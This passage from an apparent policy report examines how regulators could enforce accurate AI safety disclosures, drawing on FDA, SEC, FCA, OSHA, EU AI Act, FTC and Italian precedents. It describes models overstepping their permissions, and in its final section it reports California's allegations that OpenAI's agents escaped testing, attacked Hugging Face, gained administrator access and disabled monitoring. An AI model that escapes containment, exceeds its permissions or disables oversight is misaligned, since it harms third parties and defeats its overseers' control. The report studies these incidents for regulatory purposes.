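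The preliminary letters seem to work quickly. According to CenterWatch, researchers obtained 58 of them, and 57 concerned missing results. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reported a median of 22 days between a letter and the submission of the missing information. The FDA was not yet publishing these letters. But the researchers had no comparison group of similar trials whose sponsors received no letter, so some recipients might have submitted their results anyway.

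The FDA has rarely gone beyond preliminary letters. The law firm McDermott counted 232 of them since 2013, along with eight formal notices and no fines, in *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. The trade journalist Marissa Russo (2026) reported two more noncompliance letters, which the FDA sent to Duchesnay and Addex in October, in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*. If both are formal notices, the FDA has issued at least ten.

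The FDA has also moved slowly when it did escalate. Seven of its first eight formal notices are dated in its *ClinicalTrials.gov* list, and the matching preliminary letters appear in its *Pre-Notices for Potential Noncompliance*. The formal notices came between about nine months and just over two years after the preliminary letters, which gave recipients only 30 days. Morgan Lewis (2025), another law firm, describes a trial that finished in December 2019. The FDA wrote to the organisation in September 2023 and issued a formal notice in December 2024, after what the agency called "extensive" correspondence.

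The FDA (2024) defended this patience in its answer to campaigners who had petitioned it to send at least 250 preliminary letters a year. It said it gives recipients more time if they are working promptly to correct the problem, and that it must prove a violation before it can collect a fine, in proceedings that can include a hearing and two levels of appeal. It also has to check by hand, sometimes in confidential files, whether the law covers a trial.

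Meanwhile, many other sponsors did not report. The FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were highly likely to require them. On 30 March 2026, it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, over nine times the number that had received preliminary letters in the previous 13 years. It described the reminders as an extra step before it considered regulatory action. The preliminary letters may therefore have worked on their recipients while giving other sponsors little reason to worry.

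FDA commissioner Marty Makary said companies far too often suppress unfavourable results. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, a reply by lawyers on FDA Law Blog, says that in their experience most failures come from poor internal processes. If they are right, a letter is a sensible first step, because it alerts somebody who can fix the process.

Unlike the FDA, which oversees thousands of trial sponsors, AI regulators supervise perhaps a few dozen leading developers, so they can write to them about every serious error they find. But these errors are harder to correct. A sponsor that receives a letter about missing results knows what to submit, while a developer that has published a false failure rate first has to find out what went wrong. Corrections to system cards will therefore probably take longer than the 22-day median.

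### Comment letters and the end of the FCA's private warnings

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) handles doubtful filings through comment letters. Its staff ask the company to explain or amend a passage, usually within ten business days, and may send several rounds. The SEC must review every listed company at least once every three years, so a letter carries less stigma than an accusation. The SEC keeps the correspondence private during the review and publishes it no earlier than 20 business days after the review ends.

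Investors can then see what the staff questioned and how the company answered. But during the delay, insiders know more than the public. Dechow, Lawrence and Ryans found in 2016 that insiders sold more shares than usual before the SEC released letters about how their companies recorded revenue. An AI developer's executives could do the same if a private warning about a false safety claim threatened the share price.

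The FCA no longer uses private warnings. It issued them to tell a firm or individual that a problem was serious enough for it to consider a fine or public censure, without deciding whether anyone had broken a rule. The FCA's *Our Enforcement Guide and greater transparency of our enforcement investigations* (2025) removed them from its list of enforcement tools, after a consultation in which just over half of those who commented opposed the change. Opponents wanted to keep a quick way of resolving cases and feared that the regulator would instead publish its concerns or open more investigations. Supporters said a warning could damage a firm's reputation without giving the firm the chance it would have in formal action to challenge the accusation.

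The change has limited practical effect. The FCA said it had not used private warnings for some time and could achieve the same purpose through ordinary correspondence. It still tells firms privately about its concerns and what they should do. An AI regulator could do the same, but it should make clear whether a letter is a warning, because a developer may not realise that a friendly email could count against it later.

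### A simulated regulator

No AI regulator has a long enough record to show how developers respond to warnings. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a regulator with interventions of increasing severity and a waiting period between them. Six simulated developers compete for customers over 40 monthly rounds. Language models can make the strategic decisions of the developers, funders and regulator, while fixed rules determine test scores and customers' choices. In one run, the leading developer lost 36 percentage points of market share after a critical incident, and the regulator ordered an audit five rounds later.

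The audit happened within a single run, so it cannot show what the regulator's action changed. The researchers were studying whether private test questions make benchmark scores more informative, and they did not compare a regulator that escalates with one that doesn't. The simulated developers also have no false safety claims to correct, because they don't write system cards and their scores come from an evaluator. Dave and colleagues propose a further experiment in which a developer promises to spend a certain amount on safety and a regulator later checks whether it did.

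Even that experiment could not show a regulator how often real developers would obey a warning, because the result would depend on what the researchers assumed about the cost of compliance, the chance of detection and the developers' motives. Dave and colleagues therefore describe their simulation as a source of hypotheses. A regulator could use it to notice, for instance, that a long waiting period lets a developer release another model before the next step, but would have to check real cases to learn whether this happens.

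### Secrecy and repeat offenders

Private warnings can hide a pattern of inaccurate disclosures. If the developer in the running example received a private warning for each of its first two cards, a customer reading the third would have no reason to distrust it. California's Attorney General might not know about a warning from the AI Office. The public could not tell whether a regulator had warned the same company five times without penalising it.

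Publishing the FDA's preliminary letters lets outsiders see which companies have received more than one and ask why. The agency began publishing them in December 2023, saying that this would make its work more transparent and might improve compliance. Anyone can now see that Denovo Biopharma received letters in December 2023 and April 2024 about different trials, and that Bausch and Lomb received letters in 2014 and 2023. The letters allege only potential violations.

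The argument for confidentiality is that companies correct errors faster when they don't have to defend themselves in public. A developer that expects headlines may let its lawyers write the reply and admit as little as possible. *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, published by The Good Men Project, reports the view of Nicholas DeVito, who studies research integrity, that the FDA did not need to make its notices public because telling sponsors about the problem might be enough. The 22-day median is consistent with his view, since it shows that private letters can produce quick corrections, but it does not show that public letters would have been slower.

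For system cards, a private warning involves limited secrecy. A properly marked correction shows readers that the old figure was wrong, and only the regulator's role stays hidden. The objection to secrecy is stronger for the EU's Model Reports, where both the error and the correction can remain confidential.

The SEC's delayed publication seems the best compromise. A regulator could keep its first letter private until the developer corrects the card or the deadline passes, and publish it soon afterwards with the developer's reply. For a Model Report, it could publish a summary without the dangerous technical details. The developer would have a short time to investigate without public pressure, and customers would eventually learn how often the developer had been warned.

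### When to move beyond a warning

A regulator can make its threats more credible by publishing its criteria for escalation. According to Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020), the FDA told sponsors that it would pay particular attention to anyone with a pattern of noncompliance and to trials with several violations. The formal notices that follow stay public permanently, even after the sponsor corrects the problem, according to CU Anschutz's *Q & A* for its researchers.

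For AI disclosures, the regulator should skip the private warning if it has good evidence that the developer lied, or if the error leaves people exposed to serious danger. Otherwise it should warn privately first, and escalate if the developer misses the deadline without a good reason, publishes a correction that is also false, or repeats the fault in a later document. An unrelated mistake may deserve a new warning. But a developer that keeps making unrelated mistakes probably has poor checks, and the regulator would have good reason to ask for an audit.

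In the running example, one warning about all three cards would be fair if the developer published them before anyone noticed the error. If the regulator warned the developer after the first card, and the developer corrected the figure but used the same faulty program for the second, the regulator should move to public censure or a penalty, even if nobody at the company meant to deceive.

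## Public censure

Public censure can hurt a developer even without a fine, because the people who deal with the company may start to treat it differently.

A customer who learns that a model oversteps its permissions in 3% of runs, rather than 1%, may give it less access or buy from a rival. Investors may expect lower sales and pay less for the shares. Researchers may refuse to work for a company that published a false safety result, or press their managers to fix the tests. An insurer that covers damage by AI agents may raise its premiums or insist on an outside audit. Rival developers may check their own scoring programs to avoid being censured too.

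In an early draft of *Regulation by Shaming*, the economist Matthew Johnson (2017) separates publicity's effect on the named company (specific deterrence) from its effect on others that want to avoid the same publicity (general deterrence). He adds that publicity may simply remind managers that a rule exists and is enforced. As evidence that customers can react, he cites research showing that BP's margins and sales volumes fell in the weeks after its 2010 oil spill. But that disaster killed 11 workers and dominated the news, so a wrong number in a system card will probably provoke a much weaker reaction.

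### Findings and accusations

Readers can easily mistake an accusation for a finding. The Midas Project, a watchdog, filed a complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, but no regulator has confirmed its allegation. Stelling and colleagues gave most safety frameworks low scores against criteria the researchers chose, but they did not find or allege that any company had broken the law. When the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies, it told the public only that it had questions. The California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI goes further, but he has yet to prove its allegations.

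A regulator or court makes a finding after weighing the evidence and the company's answer. Even a settlement may not amount to a finding, because companies often settle with the FTC without admitting wrongdoing.

### What AI regulators can publish

The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). A developer therefore shouldn't face conflicting findings from several national regulators about the same Model Report.

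The Commission might name a company when it sends its preliminary findings, before considering the company's reply. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it announced preliminary findings against X in July 2024 and fined the company in December 2025. If it did the same under the AI Act, a developer could stand publicly accused for more than a year before the Commission decided whether there had been a breach.

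The European Commission's *Article 101* page says that the Commission must inform the AI Board about fines as appropriate, but the article does not require it to inform the public. The Digital Services Act expressly requires the Commission to publish its main decisions. The Commission will probably publish fines under the AI Act too, since a secret fine would do little to deter other developers.

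The European Commission's procedural rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They generally bar the Commission from disclosing business secrets and other confidential information it obtains for its proceedings. The Commission can set a deadline for a company to mark the parts of a decision that the company considers confidential. A failure rate would seldom reveal how a developer built its model, so the Commission should usually be able to publish both the false rate and the true one.

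The Attorneys General of California, New York and Illinois can make accusations public by filing a lawsuit, but a court has to decide whether the accusations are true. California court records are generally open, and a company that wants to seal a document has to persuade a judge. In what it publishes, any regulator should leave out details that would help criminals, such as the wording of a request that got past a filter.

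### What publicity did for workplace safety

In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a national policy of issuing a press release when an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. It sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications but did not announce the cutoff. A workplace with $41,000 in fines is probably much like one with $39,000, but OSHA was far more likely to publicise the first. Johnson (2020) used this difference in publicity to estimate its effect on other workplaces.

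An OSHA press release led to 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, and workers there also suffered fewer injuries. By comparison, an ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%, according to research cited in the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to match the effect of one press release. In his 2017 draft, he had estimated 40 or more, which he called conservative, so the exact figure is less reliable than the general finding.

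An AI regulator should expect much less from a single announcement. In a presentation of *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2022) reported that workplaces up to 50 kilometres away improved 75% as much as they would have if OSHA had inspected each one. Together with the figure of 210 inspections, this implies that a press release influenced roughly 280 workplaces. If censuring one AI developer had the same effect on ten rivals, it would be worth between seven and eight inspections. The rivals also have lawyers who follow regulators closely, so they have less to learn from a press release than a small factory that OSHA has never visited does.

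Workplaces improved only in areas with strong unions. Johnson infers that employers were trying to avoid costly demands from their workers, who could use the publicity in negotiations. Few AI researchers belong to unions, but skilled ones are scarce and can threaten to leave. They may have less reason to do so, however, because a misreported failure rate mainly endangers customers or strangers, while workplace violations endanger the workers themselves.

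The evidence that publicity reforms the named company is weaker. In an early version of the study, Johnson (2014) found signs of better compliance at workplaces that OSHA had publicised, but most estimates were not statistically significant, probably because the sample was small. Censuring a developer that keeps publishing wrong figures may therefore influence its rivals more than the developer itself.

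### What publicity cost British companies

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) measured how investors reacted to penalties announced in the UK from January 2001 to January 2011. During that period, British regulators normally kept an investigation secret until they announced the breach and the penalty together, so investors learned almost everything on one day. In the United States, the news often comes out over several years.

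The researchers began with 341 announcements, of which 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They removed cases in which the news had leaked, the regulator had not stated the compensation, or other events could have moved the share price. For the remaining 40, they compared the change in share price over three days with the change they expected from the movement of the whole stock market. They subtracted the fine and any compensation from the difference, and treated the rest as the cost of a damaged reputation.

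| Who was harmed | Cases | Unexpected change in share price | Fine and compensation, as share of company value | Change attributed to reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors | 26 | −2.62% | 0.31% | −2.31% |
| Third parties | 14 | +0.24% | 0.19% | +0.43% |
| All cases | 40 | −1.68% | 0.27% | −1.41% |

Armour and colleagues report that the loss of reputation was nearly nine times the fines. The loss was about five times the fines and compensation combined.

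Companies lost value when they had harmed customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable financial products or publishing misleading advertisements. When they had harmed people they did no business with, for example through weak controls on money laundering, their shares rose slightly, which could easily be chance. The average fine was larger in these cases, so smaller fines cannot explain the difference. Customers may leave a company that cheats them, but they may not care whether their bank helped a stranger launder money.

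Fourteen cases are too few to show that investors never care about harm to third parties. But the contrast remained when the researchers added back most of the cases they had removed.

### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

The 1% claim in the running example resembles a misleading advertisement. Customers who trusted it may have let the model work on servers it should not have accessed, and they have good reason to be angry.

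A false claim about a filter against biological weapons is more like a failure to stop money laundering, because the victims could be people who have never used the model. The British results suggest that censure would hurt a developer least for false claims of this kind, which could do the most harm. In a column for VoxEU, Armour, Mayer and Polo argue that regulators should impose much larger penalties for wrongs against third parties, because damage to a firm's reputation does not punish those wrongs.

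AI customers might react more strongly than bank customers did. If a developer publishes a false result about viruses, its customers may wonder whether its reliability figures are false too. Investors may also fear that a catastrophe would lead a government to ban the model. But neither reaction is certain enough for a regulator to rely on censure alone when a false claim endangers the public.

### Naming a company before a finding

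In February 2024, the FCA proposed to name companies under investigation when doing so would serve the public interest, rather than only in exceptional circumstances. Customers could then protect themselves sooner, witnesses might come forward, and other companies could correct similar conduct. The FCA's investigations lasted 42 months on average in 2023/24. An AI developer could replace its model several times while customers waited that long for an announcement.

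Companies objected that the public would treat an investigation as proof of guilt. The FCA had told a House of Lords committee that 56% of its investigations ended without further action, according to UK Parliament's *Lords report concludes that naming and shaming is not the way* (2025). A company whose case is closed this way has no finding to clear its name, although the closure does not prove that it obeyed the rules. Companies also warned that a small firm could lose its customers and funding before the investigation ended, and that people would guess which managers were under suspicion.

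The FCA answered that its investigations had become faster and that none of those opened into regulated firms since April 2023 had closed without action. This record covered a short period, and investigations still under way could change it. The FCA also said that share prices often did not move when it announced regulatory activity, and that they typically moved when an announcement gave details of the likely cost, such as a large compensation bill.

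The FCA tried to win over its critics by offering companies ten days' notice instead of one business day, according to the law firm CMS's *Regulator retreat*. It also agreed to consider the effect on the company. Most of the industry still objected, and the FCA dropped the plan in March 2025. Firms, industry bodies and professional advisers submitted 61 of the 65 responses to the second consultation, so the opposition does not show that the public preferred secrecy.

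The FCA kept its exceptional-circumstances rule and added three situations in which it may publicise an investigation early. It may name companies it suspects of operating without the required authorisation or of committing certain crimes, confirm an investigation that the company or a public body has already disclosed, and describe an investigation without naming anyone. Confirming investigations that are already public would suit AI regulators, since it can correct rumours without adding a new accusation. Anonymous announcements would work less well, because there are so few leading developers that readers could often guess the name, perhaps wrongly.

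If customers are in danger now, an AI regulator could warn them about the disputed claim without accusing the developer of a breach. In the running example, it could advise customers not to rely on the 1% figure until it finished checking the claim. The warning would still hurt sales, so the regulator should first have strong evidence, such as a repeated test with a clear result.

### What a fair censure would say

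Suppose that the developer corrected its first card after a private warning but used the same faulty program for its second model. It then gave the wrong figure in answer to a formal request from the Commission. After hearing the developer, the Commission could publish this summary with its decision on a fine:

> We find that the company negligently gave us an incorrect failure rate. In reply to our request of 3 May, it said that its model took unauthorised actions in at most 1% of test runs. Our experts read a random sample of 1,000 of the company's own test runs and found unauthorised actions in 30, where the company's scoring program had counted 10. A customer who gives the model 10,000 similar tasks should expect it to overstep its permissions about 300 times, not 100. We had warned the company about the same program in January, after it published a wrong figure for an earlier model.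 The company accepts our count. It says that its engineers believed they had repaired the program, and we found no evidence that anyone meant to mislead us. But nobody at the company checked the program's results against a sample of test runs before using it again. On 20 September, the company published a corrected system card that gives the rate as 3%. Customers who relied on the old figure should review the permissions they give the model. We have not assessed the card's other claims. We have withheld the test tasks so that developers cannot train models on them. The company can challenge this decision in the Court of Justice of the European Union.

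Without the sentence about intent, many readers would assume the developer had lied. The developer's explanation lets readers judge whether the Commission dealt with it fairly. The limit on the finding matters because one wrong failure rate does not mean the card's other results are all false.

The regulator should show the developer the text a few days before publication so that the developer can point out factual errors and confidential details, but should not let it negotiate the conclusion. If a court later overturns the decision, the regulator should say so at the top of the same page and tell everyone who received the original announcement.

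### When censure loses its force

Customers may learn less from each new finding than from the one before. Suppose that a customer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer tests its models carelessly, and that a careless developer is four times as likely as a careful one to receive a finding. One finding raises the customer's estimate to 80%, a second to 94% and a third to about 98%, by which point a customer who was willing to leave has probably left.

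Repetition can also make censure stronger if customers excused the first error as bad luck. A second error is harder to excuse when the regulator finds that the developer ignored a warning. The regulator should therefore publish the developer's history with each new finding, so that customers do not mistake a third error for an isolated bug.

Armour and colleagues found larger losses from announcements after the 2007 financial crisis, when regulators became more active, although they had expected announcements to matter less. Three small companies account for much of that result, so it is weak evidence that censure remains effective when it is frequent.

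A customer also needs another developer to switch to. Only a few companies make the most capable models, and a business that has built its software around one of them may need months to switch. It also may not know whether a rival is any better. If a rival claims a failure rate of 1% and nobody has checked it, that rival would look safer than the developer that has just corrected its figure to 3%, even if the rival's true rate is 5%. The regulator could prevent this by running the same test on the rival models and publishing the results together.

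A privately owned developer has no public share price to fall on the day of the announcement. Its investors can still demand better terms when it next raises money, but that may be months later. A listed company such as Alphabet, Google's owner, earns money from many other products, so a finding about one model may barely affect its value. The British study found proportionately smaller losses at larger companies, although this result did not hold in some of the researchers' checks.

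Finally, customers have to hear about the finding and understand it. Johnson found that OSHA's press releases had larger effects in areas with strong local newspapers. Few general reporters have time to investigate a scoring program, and a headline about an AI that "disobeys its users" would exaggerate a 3% failure rate. A regulator can help by stating how many failures a customer should expect in 10,000 tasks and what to do about them.

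## Formal directions, binding commitments and court orders

A developer can put up with public censure, lose a few customers and leave the wrong figure online. A formal direction from a regulator or an injunction from a court removes that choice. It also makes the next violation easier to prove. In the running example, the regulator had to test the model or read hundreds of test runs to show that the 1% claim was false. Once the developer is under an order to correct the figure by 20 September, the regulator can prove a violation just by looking at the document on 21 September.

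### What an order can require

| Order | In the running example | How to check compliance | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the document | Replace "at most 1%" with the true rate and show the old figure beside it | Read the new version | The new figure may also be wrong |
| Notify people who relied on it | Email every business that lets the model work on its servers | Compare the emails with the customer list | Customers may not read the email |
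| Rerun the tests | Repair the scoring program and score every run again | Have an outsider read a random sample | The developer may leave out unfavourable runs |
| Accept an outside monitor | Let an independent expert check the results before each release for three years | Read her reports and interview her without the developer present | She may come to depend on the developer |
| Restrict the model | Stop it from administering servers until extra monitoring works | Try the disabled function | People may still have downloaded copies |

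An order should describe a result that both sides can recognise. If a court told the developer only to "improve its testing", the developer could make any small change and claim success. American judges are also reluctant to punish a company for disobeying a vague order. An order to "monitor" models would be similarly vague. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and similar organisations have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test. An order should therefore say which actions the monitoring must catch and how soon a person must respond.

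An outside monitor is useful when a regulator no longer trusts a company to report on itself. Volkswagen had to accept one for three years after it pleaded guilty in 2017 to cheating on emissions tests. But a monitor can miss the problem. Under a 2012 FTC order, Facebook had to hire an outside firm to assess its privacy controls every two years. The accounting firm PwC concluded that the controls had worked well enough in the two years to February 2017, even though Facebook had learned during that period that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on its users. The regulator should therefore choose or at least approve the monitor, and sometimes check its work.

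### Measures under Article 93 of the EU AI Act

Article 93 lets the European Commission "request" three kinds of measure from the provider of a general-purpose model, where necessary and appropriate. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply, so these requests are not optional.

The Commission can ask a provider to take appropriate steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54. This power is best suited to correcting inaccurate documents, because Article 53 covers the technical documentation and the information that a provider gives to companies building products on its model. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

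The list leaves out Article 55, which requires providers to evaluate their models and reduce systemic risk. To make a provider reduce such a risk, the Commission must use a separate power with a stricter condition. The AI Office's own evaluation of the model under Article 92 must first have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. If a Model Report contains a false failure rate and the same figure appears in the technical documentation, the Commission could avoid this condition by ordering the provider to correct the documentation.

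The Commission would have more trouble getting a public system card corrected, because the Act does not require providers to publish one. It could order the developer in the running example to correct its confidential file, but might have no clear power to make the developer correct the public card that most customers read.

The third kind of measure is to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems rather than models, but the Commission would probably apply the same meanings. Withdrawal prevents further supply, while recall also stops people from using what they already have. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can do both within hours. If people have downloaded the weights, the developer can stop offering them but can't get the copies back.

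Before requesting any measure, the AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the provider. With or without a dialogue, the Commission must give reasons for the measure. It must also allow the provider at least ten working days to comment, unless the matter is too urgent.

During the dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce that risk. The Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The provider avoids a longer dispute, and the public may get a safeguard sooner. A promise to have an outsider check the failure rate before the next release might qualify, since it could prevent an unsafe release, but a promise merely to correct a number probably would not.

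Article 101 also leaves a gap in the penalties. It mentions providers that fail to comply with a requested measure, but not providers that break a binding commitment. EU competition law and the Digital Services Act expressly allow fines for broken commitments. The Commission could argue that a binding commitment counts as a measure under Article 93, but the provider would reply that it had volunteered the commitment and the Commission had requested nothing. The Commission could avoid this argument by formally requesting the promised action after a breach and fining the provider if it still refused.

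By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any measure or binding commitment under Article 93.

### Whether a wrong document can take a model off the market

Article 93 sets no separate condition for withdrawing or recalling a model, so a provider can't defeat either measure just by arguing that the Commission has found only a documentation error. But the measure must be necessary and appropriate, and EU courts expect authorities to choose the least burdensome measure that would work. If the developer in the running example can correct its figure from 1% to 3% in a week, the Commission would struggle to justify taking the model away from thousands of customers.

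The Commission could justify restricting a model if the error hid a danger. Suppose the developer reported that its filters blocked 99.5% of requests for help with growing a dangerous virus, when they blocked 60%. The Commission would learn of the danger from a corrected number, but the correction would not protect anyone. It could therefore restrict the model until the filters worked, though it should first have the AI Office test them. It could also justify a restriction if the developer refused to correct the document, or if the test records were too poor to establish the real rate.

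Inaccurate documentation alone is probably not enough to justify withdrawing or recalling a model. The Commission would also need to show a serious risk, or that milder measures had failed. One could argue that a model should not be on the market without reliable documentation, because regulators depend on it to find dangers. But the Act doesn't require the Commission to approve documents before a release, and a temporary restriction would usually give it enough time to check them.

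### What Italy obtained from DeepSeek

In June 2025, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It suspected that DeepSeek had not warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. In December 2025, the authority closed the case by making DeepSeek's commitments binding.

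DeepSeek agreed to give Italian users clearer and more prominent warnings, including in Italian. It also promised to work on reducing hallucinations and to report its actions to the authority. The authority did not decide whether the original warnings had broken the law.

Anyone can check the warnings by opening the chatbot. The promise to reduce hallucinations is much harder to enforce unless it specifies a test and a target. If a model gives false answers to 10% of one set of questions and 8% of another, the company could claim an improvement when it had only switched to easier questions. In the running example, a regulator should accept a promise to "reduce unauthorised actions" only if it specifies the test, the starting rate and the date.

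If DeepSeek breaks its commitments, the authority can fine it up to €10 million without first proving that the old warnings were unlawful. For repeated breaches, the authority can suspend its business for up to 30 days. Italian law bars the authority from accepting commitments when a practice is both clearly unfair and serious. An AI regulator could adopt a similar limit for developers that lie, because a settlement without a finding would leave customers unsure whether the company had deceived them.

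The Italian case took about six months, so commitments can bring changes fairly quickly. But DeepSeek only had to explain a well-known weakness more clearly. A developer that has to correct a false failure rate may first need weeks to work out the correct rate.

### Why the FTC's penalties often come later

The FTC usually ends a deception case with a consent order, a settlement that binds the company. FTC staff investigate and draft a complaint, the company agrees to terms, and the commissioners vote on them. The public then has 30 days to comment before the order becomes final.

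Workado, which claimed 98% accuracy for its AI-text detector, accepted such an order in 2025 and paid no fine. It may not claim that its detection products work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes the claim. It must also keep the evidence, email customers about the settlement, and send the FTC a compliance report after one year and then annually for three more years.

Congress has not given the FTC a general power to fine companies for a first deceptive claim. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency's power to seek injunctions does not allow it to recover customers' money. The FTC can seek penalties for a first violation in some cases, such as when a company knowingly breaks one of its specific rules, but it has no rule about AI failure rates. Once a company is under a final order, however, a court can impose a penalty for each violation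 of that order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC alleged that it had violated a 2012 privacy order.

The system favours a developer that makes all its false claims before the FTC issues an order. If the developer in the running example publishes its three cards during the investigation, it may pay no FTC penalty for any of them. If the order comes after the first card, it could face penalties for both later cards. An order that banned only the first model's 1% claim would not cover the second model, but the FTC can make an order broader than the original violation. Here, the order should cover every numerical safety claim the developer makes about its models.

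South Korea's AI Basic Act also provides for an order before a fine. If the Ministry of Science and ICT finds that a developer of a very large model has not met its safety duties, it can order the developer to stop or correct the violation, and it can fine a developer that ignores the order up to 30 million won (about $20,000). The government promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposed fines. A large developer could easily afford the fine, so compliance probably depends more on the company's wish to stay on good terms with the ministry.

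### California's investigation of OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The case concerns how OpenAI ran its tests and what it said about their safety. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that no court has ruled on the allegations.

In September, California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of July's attack on Hugging Face. His office then served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said at the time that the company looked forward to continuing to work with the office and would provide information about the incident.

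Bonta sued OpenAI 47 days later and accused it of obstruction. According to the complaint, OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The messages described only some incidents, and in general terms. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that his office also said OpenAI had not answered the office's detailed questions. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office.

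A judge could settle much of this dispute by comparing the subpoena with what OpenAI handed over. Some redactions may be legitimate, for instance if they protect legal advice or the security of a company that an agent attacked. Those reasons would not justify withholding a basic list of incidents. The lawsuit also lets Bonta demand documents, question witnesses under oath, and ask the judge to intervene if OpenAI refuses.

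### What California alleges

California Attorney General Rob Bonta says OpenAI told customers and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. He says these assurances were misleading because OpenAI broke its own policies and kept running experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. He also alleges that in the weeks before July's attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

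Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, reports Bonta's more specific allegation that OpenAI lacked the continuous, robust monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project had earlier made a similar accusation that OpenAI had not followed the framework, but it concerned different safeguards and models.

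OpenAI has acknowledged some of the facts. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. But he still has to show that particular assurances were misleading when OpenAI made them. A discovery in October that agents could disable monitoring would not prove that OpenAI knew this when it described the monitoring in June.

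Bonta also criticises OpenAI for removing safeguards from experimental models. That alone is weak evidence of deception, because developers sometimes have to test a model without safeguards to learn what it can do. The case for deception is stronger if OpenAI assured the public that it could contain such models when it had evidence that it couldn't.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". But IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been as serious as the Hugging Face attack,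 while others may have involved an agent opening a website it should not have visited.

The total also doesn't give a failure rate, because OpenAI may have run thousands of tests or millions. To judge whether a published rate was false, the court would need the number of runs, the definition of a loss of control, and the dates.

Bonta also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, and that a group of agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI. If OpenAI knew about the Australian incident before July, its later assurances about containment would be harder to defend.

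### The legal claims and the orders sought

One of the complaint's two legal claims is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove that a practice was fraudulent under this law, Bonta must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that the company intended to deceive anyone.

The other claim is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe tests. Its courts have applied the doctrine to products before. In 2017, an appeals court held paint companies responsible for a nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI could reply that most of the harm in Bonta's case is still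 only potential, and that companies such as Hugging Face can sue over their own losses. Courts elsewhere have limited the doctrine. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply it to Johnson & Johnson's marketing of opioid painkillers.

Bonta wants an injunction against further violations and an order to end the alleged nuisance. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), OpenAI would have to introduce monitoring systems and secure its testing environments. He also wants OpenAI to restore money that people lost and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. According to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

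The injunction could matter more than the money. Headwaters Wire reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October. A company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, but it would need the court's permission to abandon safeguards that an injunction requires. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a company that intentionally violates an injunction faces a further penalty, which can grow each day the violation continues.

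Pusateri says the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. Since July, he says, OpenAI has published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing such behaviour. These steps could persuade a judge to impose fewer new orders on OpenAI, but they are not a defence to the claim that its earlier assurances were misleading. Other companies' failures are not a defence either, though they might support an argument that nobody yet knew how to contain these models reliably.

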